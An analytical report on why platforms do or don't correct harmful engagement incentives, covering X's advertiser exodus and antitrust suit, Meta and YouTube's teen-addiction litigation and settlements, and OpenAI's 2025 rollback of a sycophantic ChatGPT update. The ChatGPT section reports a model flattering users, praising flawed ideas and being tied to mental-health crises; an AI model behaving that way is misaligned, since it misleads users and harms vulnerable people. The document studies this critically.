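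Subscriptions might also improve X's objective, as flat prices do in Ichihashi and Kim's model. But X's subscribers pay partly for greater reach, and those with big audiences can earn money from engagement. The subscriptions therefore give some of X's most active users more reason to provoke others.

X gave advertisers more control over which posts appear next to their ads, much as YouTube had done. In 2023 it hired Linda Yaccarino, who had run advertising sales at NBCUniversal, as chief executive. It also told investors that it wanted a wider range of advertisers and better tools for ads that aim at an immediate sale. Small businesses tend to buy such ads, and millions of them protected Facebook during the 2020 advertiser boycott. If X succeeds, it will be less vulnerable the next time big brands leave, without having changed what its feed rewards.

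### Whether the departures were an illegal boycott

In August 2024 X also sued the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) and several large companies, accusing them of organising an illegal boycott through GARM, the WFA's brand-safety alliance. X had rejoined GARM weeks before. The WFA closed the alliance within days, saying that the allegations had drained its resources but insisting that it had complied with competition law.

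American law allows a company to stop buying ads from a platform for almost any reason. Competitors who agree to stop buying together may break antitrust law, depending partly on their motive. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a boycott of white merchants by civil rights campaigners in Mississippi. In 1990 it held that lawyers had broken the law by jointly refusing court-appointed work to get higher fees. X's case falls somewhere between the two. The advertisers it sued were businesses protecting their brands, but X says they also acted because they disagreed with its moderation.

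X says GARM's members jointly withheld billions of dollars to force their standards on the company. It argued that platforms should compete by offering different standards, with each advertiser free to choose among them. In August 2026 its lawyers called the affair "an unusually brazen group boycott", according to MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026). The advertisers told the court that X had alienated its own customers and was using a lawsuit to win back business it had lost in the market. Both sides thus claimed to be defending market discipline, but they disagreed over whether X had lost the revenue through advertisers' independent choices or through collusion.

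The timing gives more support to the advertisers' account. General Motors left within a day of the purchase, and many companies left in November 2023 just after Musk's post and the Media Matters report, so each had an obvious reason of its own. If GARM had been holding back money that its members wanted to spend, revenue should also have recovered once GARM closed. Revenue grew by about 7% in 2025 and then fell again. This evidence is not decisive, because advertisers who had moved their budgets elsewhere may have seen no reason to move them back, and being sued by X may have discouraged them.

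US District Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit in March 2026. She ruled that X had not shown harm of the kind that federal antitrust law covers, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). This test concerns damage to competition, so a plaintiff can lose a great deal of money and still fail it. A court can also dismiss a case on this ground without deciding whether the companies coordinated.

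X and the WFA settled in late July. The WFA said GARM's closure was permanent and it would not create anything similar. Both said new approaches to brand safety would benefit brands, platforms and consumers. X continued its case against ten advertisers, and in early August it asked an appeals court to revive it. A week later the Justice Department sided with X, as MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reported.

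The Federal Trade Commission had already taken a similar step in June 2025, when it let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom not steer clients' money away from publishers because of their politics, unless a client asked it to.

The outcome of the appeal matters for other platforms too. If courts treat joint standards or public campaigns as evidence of an illegal agreement, companies will still be able to leave a platform one at a time, but leaving together, which hurts a platform most, will carry more legal risk.

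### Why the loss did not force a return

X survived the loss of advertisers partly by cutting its costs. By April 2023 Musk had cut the staff by about 80%, to roughly 1,500. The prospectus gives results for the division that now contains X and xAI, the company that makes Grok. In 2023, when advertising on X supplied most of its revenue, the division earned $1.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs. Its full operating result that year was a loss of $4.0 billion, but X was still taking in more from customers than it spent on day-to-day operations, before interest on the loans for the purchase. Some of the savings came from employing fewer moderators, a policy that drove advertisers away but also helped X survive without them.

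X was also a private company for more than three years, from the purchase until SpaceX sold shares to the public. It had no share price for investors to drive down after a bad quarter, as Facebook's investors did in 2018, and no outside shareholders who could try to replace the chief executive. Unless X missed its interest payments, which would have allowed its lenders to intervene, the decision was Musk's.

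In April 2022, just after making his offer for Twitter, Musk told an audience that a trusted and inclusive public platform mattered to the future of civilisation and that "I don't care about the economics at all." He had reason to say so while seeking control of the company. But according to Techdirt, he promised investors $12 billion of advertising revenue in 2027, about eight times the rate X was achieving in the second quarter of 2026. His behaviour fits his public statement better. In November 2023 he acknowledged that an advertising boycott could kill X, and still told the advertisers to stay away.

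Musk's other businesses began supporting X only in March 2025, when xAI bought it. SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026. This support therefore cannot explain why X did not change course in the first two and a half years, but it makes a change much less likely now. Advertising used to supply about 90% of Twitter's revenue, but it supplied only about 5% of SpaceX's in the second quarter of 2026.

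SpaceX's largest new source of income is unrelated to social media. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* reported that the AI developer Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. One month's payment is more than Twitter earned from advertising in its last full quarter before the purchase. Revenue from the division that includes X reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), and SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September (SpaceX, 2026, *Form 10-Q*). Winning back every advertiser would be worth about $2.7 billion a year, which SpaceX can easily do without.

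SpaceX's sale of shares to the public has not given outsiders much influence. Musk holds shares that carry ten votes each, and SpaceX warned buyers that he could decide any matter that requires shareholders' approval. Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta, so concentrated voting power doesn't by itself explain the difference between the two companies. Meta gets nearly all of its revenue from advertising, so if its owner ignored a two-thirds fall in that revenue, no other business could cover the company's costs.

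SpaceX now values X partly for what it contributes to Grok. In its prospectus, SpaceX calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products, because Grok uses what people post and reaches many of its users through the app. Advertisers have little power over that value, but users have more, since X would be worth much less to SpaceX if people stopped posting there.

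## Teenagers' time on Instagram and YouTube

In lawsuits that reached American juries in 2026, teenagers, parents and state governments accused Meta and YouTube of building services that young people could not stop using. If they are right, the harm came with more usage and more ads shown, so managers at the two companies would not have seen the problem in their sales figures. Elon Musk, by contrast, could see how much revenue X was losing and chose to accept the loss.

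Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury on 18 February 2026 that Meta would have learned of problems from the market. He said people think Meta gains by taking as much of their attention as it can, but if they were not having a good experience, "why would they keep using the product?" He added that people who don't feel safe in a community eventually join another one, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*.

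### Goals for time spent

A 2016 internal email described Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent". Lawyers for the states showed the email to a federal court in Oakland in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. They also showed a study of how long users aged about 10 to 12 kept using the service. A California prosecutor said the study found that the younger a child starts, the better for Meta.

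In Los Angeles the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors a 2018 document that read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". A 2020 document stated that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), Meta had estimated that more than 4 million children under Instagram's minimum age of 13 were using it. Lawyers on one side picked these documents from a very large number, so the documents show what some employees wanted but are weaker evidence of what the company did.

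The most recent figures are internal "milestones" that Lanier produced, in which the average user's daily time on Instagram rises from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. That is a 15% increase, or about 36 more hours a year. The milestones cover users of all ages and could be forecasts or targets.

Lanier compared them with Zuckerberg's earlier statement to Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent. Zuckerberg replied that Meta once had such goals, but that he had dropped them in favour of "utility and value". Two weeks later, a New Mexico jury watched a deposition in which Zuckerberg dated the change to "sometime during 2017", according to Lee's (2026) Associated Press report, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*.

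The date fits Facebook's switch to MSI, which managers expected to reduce time spent. But Meta kept judging its products by time spent. Zuckerberg and Mosseri both later credited recommended content with increasing the time people spend on Instagram. Meta may have removed time spent from its teams' formal goals while still treating increases in it as success.

### Whether more use means more value

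Zuckerberg called time spent a proxy for whether people find Instagram valuable. He told the jury he had a "basic assumption" that people do more of something if it is useful to them. Lanier asked whether people also do more of something when they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg said that could be true, but he didn't think it applied to Instagram.

A rise in usage can't settle this disagreement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user with a moreishness of 0.5 sees three items in a session and gains 3. Suppose sessions become 15% longer, the same increase as in Instagram's milestones. The user's gain rises to 3.9 if the cause is that the user takes longer to have enough, but falls to 2.55 if the cause is that the content has become more moreish. The company sees 3.45 items per session in both cases. It can't tell them apart by churn either, because a gain of 2.55 is still better than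 nothing and the user keeps opening the app.

In the model, users also foresee their own lapses. That is a lot to expect of a child, and the plaintiff in Los Angeles started using Instagram at nine.

Meta could also learn about harm by asking users, as it did in a 2021 survey of 13- to 15-year-olds about a single week on the platform. The Next Web reports that 27% had witnessed bullying, 21% had compared themselves with others and felt worse, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances and 8.4% had seen content about self-harm. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram on well-being, testified that he had written to Meta's chief product officer about the gap between the harm users described and the much lower prevalence figures Meta reported. He also told the court that the company was "incredible at taking a metric and reducing it".

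If Béjar is right, Meta could measure the harm and had the skill to reduce it, but it had no commercial reason to give those measurements as much weight as usage.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian whom the court called Kaley, said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and worsened her depression, poor body image and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyer said she once spent 16 hours on Instagram in a single day. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled shortly before the trial.

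American law makes such cases hard to win. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post, and courts have treated a platform's selection of posts as a kind of protected speech. Kaley's lawyers therefore argued that the apps were defective products. They objected to features such as beauty filters, videos that play automatically and infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts.

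Goodrow testified in YouTube's defence that the service is not designed to maximise time. In March 2026 the jury found both companies liable, with damages of $6 million, according to Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026). Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reported that jurors had not found Zuckerberg credible. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and by mid-July both companies were appealing.

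Two teenagers were suing Meta and Snap in a second trial due to begin in Los Angeles in late October. Meta settled during jury selection and Snap the following Monday, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Thousands of similar claims remain, so the companies have a strong reason to avoid a second verdict that would raise the cost of settling them.

### The dispute over mental health

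Expert witnesses for Kaley described several studies linking regular social media use with worsening depression, anxiety and body image. Meta and Google replied that adolescent mental health is too complex to explain so simply and that social media does not directly cause mental illness. Zuckerberg testified that the existing research has not shown a causal link.

The companies have a fair objection to studies that only find a correlation. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones, which would produce the same pattern even if the apps did no harm. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, made this argument about Kaley. He accepted that she had struggled but denied that Instagram was a substantial factor, pointing to medical records of a turbulent home life, according to Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026). He and YouTube's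 lawyer argued that she had used the apps to cope with or escape her troubles.

This argument is weaker against the claim that the apps made existing troubles worse. Someone can turn to an app for comfort and still lose sleep over it, or feel uglier after an hour of looking at filtered photographs. Kaley's difficult childhood does not rule out her claim, but it makes it harder to tell how much the apps contributed. The verdict covers only her case, so it does not settle the scientific question.

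Both sides in Oakland quoted the same internal survey. The states emphasised that one teenager in five felt worse after using Meta's apps, while Meta emphasised that 41% felt positively. Both figures can be accurate, and neither proves what caused the feelings. But they show how an average can mislead. If a change to the feed slightly pleases two teenagers for every one it badly hurts, a company that looks only at the average may count it as an improvement.

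A fall in usage did not cause the companies to change. If the plaintiffs are right about causation, usage was rising while the platforms were causing harm. The companies' account would mean that there was little harm for the market to correct.

### New Mexico and Oakland

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta knew it was damaging the mental health of children, and that it had hidden its knowledge of how adults sexually exploited them on its apps. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that on 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit New Mexico users under 18 to 90 hours a month. He set no deadline for the new safeguards, and Meta said it would appeal.

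Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution. The comparison explains why a market might fail here. A factory that pollutes a river doesn't lose customers if the people downstream never buy its goods, so a court or government has to make it pay. Unlike the people downstream, teenagers are Meta's users, but the harm to them can also fail to show up in its sales.

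The Oakland trial opened on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey argued the case on behalf of 29 states, which had accused Meta of encouraging compulsive use, misleading families about the risks and illegally collecting young children's data. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The judge approved the agreement the same day it was reached, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

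Under the settlement, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must stop notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these terms. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, but the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, which will make it hard for outsiders to judge the results.

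### What the cases cost Meta

Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if its main rivals accept comparable rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. The table compares these sums with Meta's 2020 revenue of $86 billion. Revenue has grown strongly since then, so each sum is a smaller share of Meta's current revenue.

| Sum | Amount | Share of Meta's 2020 revenue |
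|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles damages, Meta and YouTube together | $6 million | 0.007% |
| New Mexico, both awards | $942 million | 1.1% |
| Settlement with the states, guaranteed, average per year | $1.2 billion | 1.4% |
| Settlement with the states, maximum, average per year | $1.7 billion | 2.0% |
| Meta's spending on Reels in 2024 | About $4 billion | 4.7% |
| States' estimate of Meta's exposure in Oakland | About $200 billion | 233% |

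The Los Angeles damages equal less than 40 minutes of Meta's 2020 revenue, but they matter as a guide to other cases. If each of the roughly 3,000 claims in the federal litigation led to the same award, the total would be $18 billion, slightly more than the maximum settlement with the states. Many claims would probably fail or settle for less.

The settlement is more than 12 times the second-largest privacy settlement by a big technology company in the past four years, according to *Meta’s $17.1 billion settlement* (Hong, 2026). It is much smaller per person than the New Mexico awards, at about $50 for each American compared with about $470 for each of New Mexico's two million residents. In 2024, Meta's spending on Reels was more than three times the settlement's guaranteed yearly payment.

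Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. Based on 2020 figures, that would be less than $860 million a year, so Meta may be paying the states about as much as it earns from advertising to teenagers. He meant the figure to show that Meta has little to gain from hooking them. However, the internal research on retention suggests Meta valued teenagers mainly as future adults. A user who joins at 13 may bring in very little for five years and then see ads for decades, so current revenue understates the incentive to recruit teenagers.

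### Which pressure came first

| Date | Change by Meta | Earlier or current pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Drops goals for time spent, by Zuckerberg's account | Interaction on Facebook is falling, while revenue grows by 47% over the year |
| 2018 | Introduces tools for managing time | Public criticism, with daily users and revenue still growing |
| 2024 | Introduces Teen Accounts, which restrict young users by default | Private lawsuits in Los Angeles since 2022 and state lawsuits since 2023 |
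| August 2026 | Agrees to time limits, a night block, hidden like counts and a ban on some filters | Verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico, with the Oakland trial under way |

The lawsuits can't explain the 2018 tools, which came at least four years earlier, and neither can lost revenue. Meta may have acted out of concern for its users or its reputation, or to protect long-term usage. The tools left users to decide whether to limit their time, and the milestones suggest that Meta still expected people to spend more time on Instagram.

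Meta introduced Teen Accounts after the states had sued, and in the same year that Zuckerberg apologised before Congress to families who blamed social media for their children's suffering. Legal and political pressure is a plausible cause, though the timing alone does not prove it. Meta's lawyer presented both changes to the Oakland court as evidence that the company takes well-being seriously.

Beauty filters give a clearer comparison because Meta first set its policy on them voluntarily. It temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, then lifted the ban even though all 18 outside experts it consulted had raised concerns. Zuckerberg said there was too little evidence of harm to justify restricting how people express themselves. Meta then allowed the filters but did not recommend them. In the settlement, it agreed to ban them for everyone under 18. Meta had not changed its view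 of the evidence, since it still denied the states' allegations, but refusing the ban would now have had worse consequences for the company.

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, as saying that damaging evidence and a pending California bill had pushed Zuckerberg to settle. Steyer campaigned for such rules and has an interest in that explanation, but the dates support it. Meta accepted the limits 20 days after the New Mexico order and in the second week of a trial in which the states estimated its potential liability at $200 billion. These changes therefore don't count as self-correction, even though Meta agreed to them.

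### What liability leaves alone

Legal liability can give a company a reason to reduce harm that doesn't show up in its sales. How well it does so depends on whether the company has to pay more when it does more harm. A tax on pollution rises with every tonne, so a factory saves money by polluting less. Meta's guaranteed payments to the states are fixed at $12.1 billion, whether teenagers' use of Instagram rises or falls. The payments therefore give it no reason to change, though the time limits and the threat of further lawsuits do. Claims by individuals and school districts can continue, and these are more like a pollution tax because a company that harms fewer people should face fewer claims.

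The courts also left the engagement objective mostly unchanged. Biedscheid granted no relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms", according to the blogger rawveg's account of his order in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*. The Oakland settlement doesn't remove infinite scroll, and a personalised feed remains the default. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, but those who can't stop watching the personalised one may be the least likely to switch.

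Time limits don't change what Instagram's ranker optimizes for, but they cap how much time any one teenager can spend on the app. New Mexico's limit averages three hours a day and the settlement's is two, while Meta's milestone for the average Instagram user in 2026 was 46 minutes. Most teenagers could therefore use Instagram considerably more before reaching either limit. The limits mainly protect the heaviest users, who may also be at greatest risk, and they do so only if Meta can identify users' ages and parents don't lift the restrictions.

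Freedom of speech may explain why the remedies don't change how Meta ranks posts. Jackson reports that some observers doubted whether even the terms Meta accepted would survive a constitutional challenge if a law or court had imposed them. A court order on how to rank posts would come even closer to regulating speech. Meta could agree to change its ranking voluntarily, but it would need a stronger reason than those that led to this settlement.

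Competition limits the restrictions Meta will accept alone. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent obligations, the daily limit for Meta's teenage users falls from two hours to one, the night block grows from six hours to nine, and Meta owes the additional $5 billion. Holt (2026) reported in *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* that Meta still publicly called on YouTube and TikTok to join it in setting time limits. Its likely motives include good publicity and avoiding the loss of teenagers' time to its rivals, which a common limit would prevent, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model.

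## ChatGPT's flattering update, 2025

ChatGPT writes its own answers instead of choosing from other people's posts, so it is not a recommender system. But OpenAI trains it partly on signs of users' approval and judges it partly by how often people come back. Such objectives can go wrong in the same way as a feed's. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, without an order from a court or regulator.

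AI researchers call this fault sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users, praises them or endorses their plans even when disagreement or criticism would help them more.

### Training on approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. In one stage, a model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In simplified form:

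reward = main score + w × approval score

The weight *w* works like the weights in a feed ranker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer has a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.3, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. When *w* is 0.2, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.86 to 0.78, but raising *w* to 0.5 puts the flattering answer ahead, 1.05 to 0.95.

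OpenAI had found that training on users' approval was good for business. GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, learned from comparisons in which users picked the better of two responses. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that early versions relying heavily on these signals were hardly any better at science or reasoning, but people loved them. One person who worked on the model said that daily users rose by a "wow" amount. Some employees warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. Low (2025) reproduces the Wall Street Journal report in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

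OpenAI had also begun to watch usage closely. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the New York Times that tracking it was controversial when the company began doing so in early 2023, and that colleagues had asked why it mattered whether people used the product (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

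### The April update

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and A/B tested a few of the best on small groups of users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off, because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and its praise was excessive. OpenAI chose to follow the favourable numbers over the testers' impression, and finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April.

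OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI admits.

Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

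OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a second explanation on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. It said this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also admitted that its pre-release checks had included no test for sycophancy, although its own guidelines told the model to avoid it. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

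The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured some of the same things the training rewarded. OpenAI's tests track thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on those tests. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged repairs to MSI by their effect on MSI.

People may have seemed to like HH in the test and hate it after the release because most users were content with it and a vocal minority was not. A test that averages over users gives little weight to a minority, even if many people read its posts on social media. This explanation is more likely than the one OpenAI's first account suggests, that users tire of flattery over time, because the complaints began almost immediately.

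### How far the rollback went

OpenAI withdrew the update much faster than Facebook fixed the angry reaction, which took nearly three years. But OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, that was also sycophantic, making it the default again for hundreds of millions of people. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

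This suggests that OpenAI was mainly protecting its reputation that weekend. Its second account mentions risks to mental health, but if those risks had been its main concern, it would have had reason to go back further. OpenAI may not have known how serious the risks were, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

Neither OpenAI's two accounts nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a loss of users or revenue. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback and more than 800 million by the end of the year. Growth on that scale could hide a small loss, but the only usage evidence about HH itself is OpenAI's A/B test, in which people came back more often. So if OpenAI feared a commercial loss, it must have expected bad publicity to cause it.

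OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future releases even when the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its checks and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which YouTube tries to estimate with surveys.

### The protest against a colder model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found the new model cold and asked for the old one back, some under the hashtag #keep4o. VentureBeat reported that Altman said OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. The company soon restored the model for paying subscribers.

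The protesters wanted more than flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the movement, found that some had built GPT-4o into their work and others regarded it as a companion. Being denied a choice turned individual complaints into a campaign. In another analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), 30% of the posts the researchers could classify were about people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI.

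OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite renewed protests. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number was probably higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries refer to hundreds of millions of daily users. The percentage also understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for subscribers. Still, a group this small could not hurt the company much by leaving.

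### Pressure to be warmer

The commercial evidence from the following months mostly favours a warmer chatbot. The Information reported in early 2026 that ChatGPT's growth had slowed after GPT-5's release. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had picked up again with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a warmer personality and were better at office work. ChatGPT had reached 910 million weekly users, 9% short of the billion OpenAI had wanted by the end of 2025.

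The colder personality was only one possible cause of the slowdown. Users had also complained that GPT-5 was a smaller advance than they expected, and Google was gaining ground with a popular image generator and then a strong new model. OpenAI also missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026, according to Techmeme's *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users* (2026), which summarizes another Wall Street Journal report but does not connect the missed targets with either model's personality.

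Managers' beliefs about the cause matter more for their later decisions. In October 2025, Turley told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

In December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had contributed to the flattery. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the data's worst effects and could now get its benefits. OpenAI says it has limited the influence of user feedback in training and balances it with expert review. The tests for sycophancy may be a lasting correction, but OpenAI did not stop training on user approval.

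### Whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots

Two experiments help to show whether the protesters were unusual. In the first, from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. A sycophantic version treated the participant's actions as justified, and the other version treated them as unjustified. People who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and reported being 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The second experiment, in which 804 people read about hypothetical conflicts, gave similar results.

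The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because few people would enjoy a chatbot instructed to find them at fault. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also included a neutral version. They had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say its advice was the most objective.

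The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with the sycophantic chatbot every other day ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. As with Instagram, people can like a product that leaves them somewhat worse off, and its maker would see only that they like it.

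Two other studies suggest that people want only so much flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money or forecasting share prices. For each task, they randomly gave each participant no chatbot, an ordinary one (62% of its arguments supported the user's first inclination) or a more sycophantic one (77%). People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though this difference is only weakly significant. They chose GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o more often when they did not know which model they were using, which suggests that the #keep4o protesters were not typical.

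*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of one model on about 400 people, who discussed politics or asked for comments on an email. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small difference.

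These results fit together if people want a moderate amount of flattery, and more of it when they discuss their own lives than when they choose an investment. A chatbot that flatters too much or too little would then lose users to competitors. Naveed and Fain's results show that the level users like best need not be the most accurate. None of the four studies measured how long people keep using a real product, so they are better evidence of initial preferences than of loyalty.

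### Safety and the lawsuits

Some of the heaviest users of the sycophantic models came to serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, before the April update, and killed himself in April. OpenAI says it is uncertain how far chatbots cause such crises and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

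Usage figures would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If all of them had left, the company would hardly have noticed. Many were probably using ChatGPT more than average.

A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in March 2025, had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This correlation does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more. Researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not act on the idea for months. It introduced such reminders on 4 August.

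Raine's parents sued later that month, so their case cannot explain the April rollback or the reminders. GPT-5 is the best example of a change for safety, because OpenAI made its default model less validating with no sign that the old one was losing users. Other families have since accused OpenAI of putting engagement before safety, and in June 2026 a group of 42 state attorneys general demanded its records on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued in October, as Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports. OpenAI now has a legal reason to limit sycophancy, regardless of the effect on usage.

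### Subscriptions and advertising

OpenAI set out its objectives in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published the day it introduced the break reminders. It wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly as evidence that ChatGPT was useful, though that measure also counts someone who comes back every day for praise as a success.

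The statement dates from before OpenAI sold advertising, and it refers to users who find ChatGPT helpful and decide to subscribe. As in Ichihashi and Kim's model, a company that charges a flat price earns nothing extra from longer use. During the code red, Altman postponed work on advertising to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Advertising strengthens the incentive to maximise time spent, the measure OpenAI had played down in August.

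## Experiments on how users and advertisers respond

In most of the cases so far, several things changed at once. ChatGPT became warmer while also getting better at office work, and Facebook lost advertisers during a pandemic. Randomised experiments avoid this problem. Economists and platforms have run many on users, but very few on advertisers.

### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether hostile posts keep people on a platform. They recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter, to install a browser extension that could alter web pages as they loaded. For two weeks, the extension recorded what everyone saw. Then, with no notice to participants, it began hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a random group of them.

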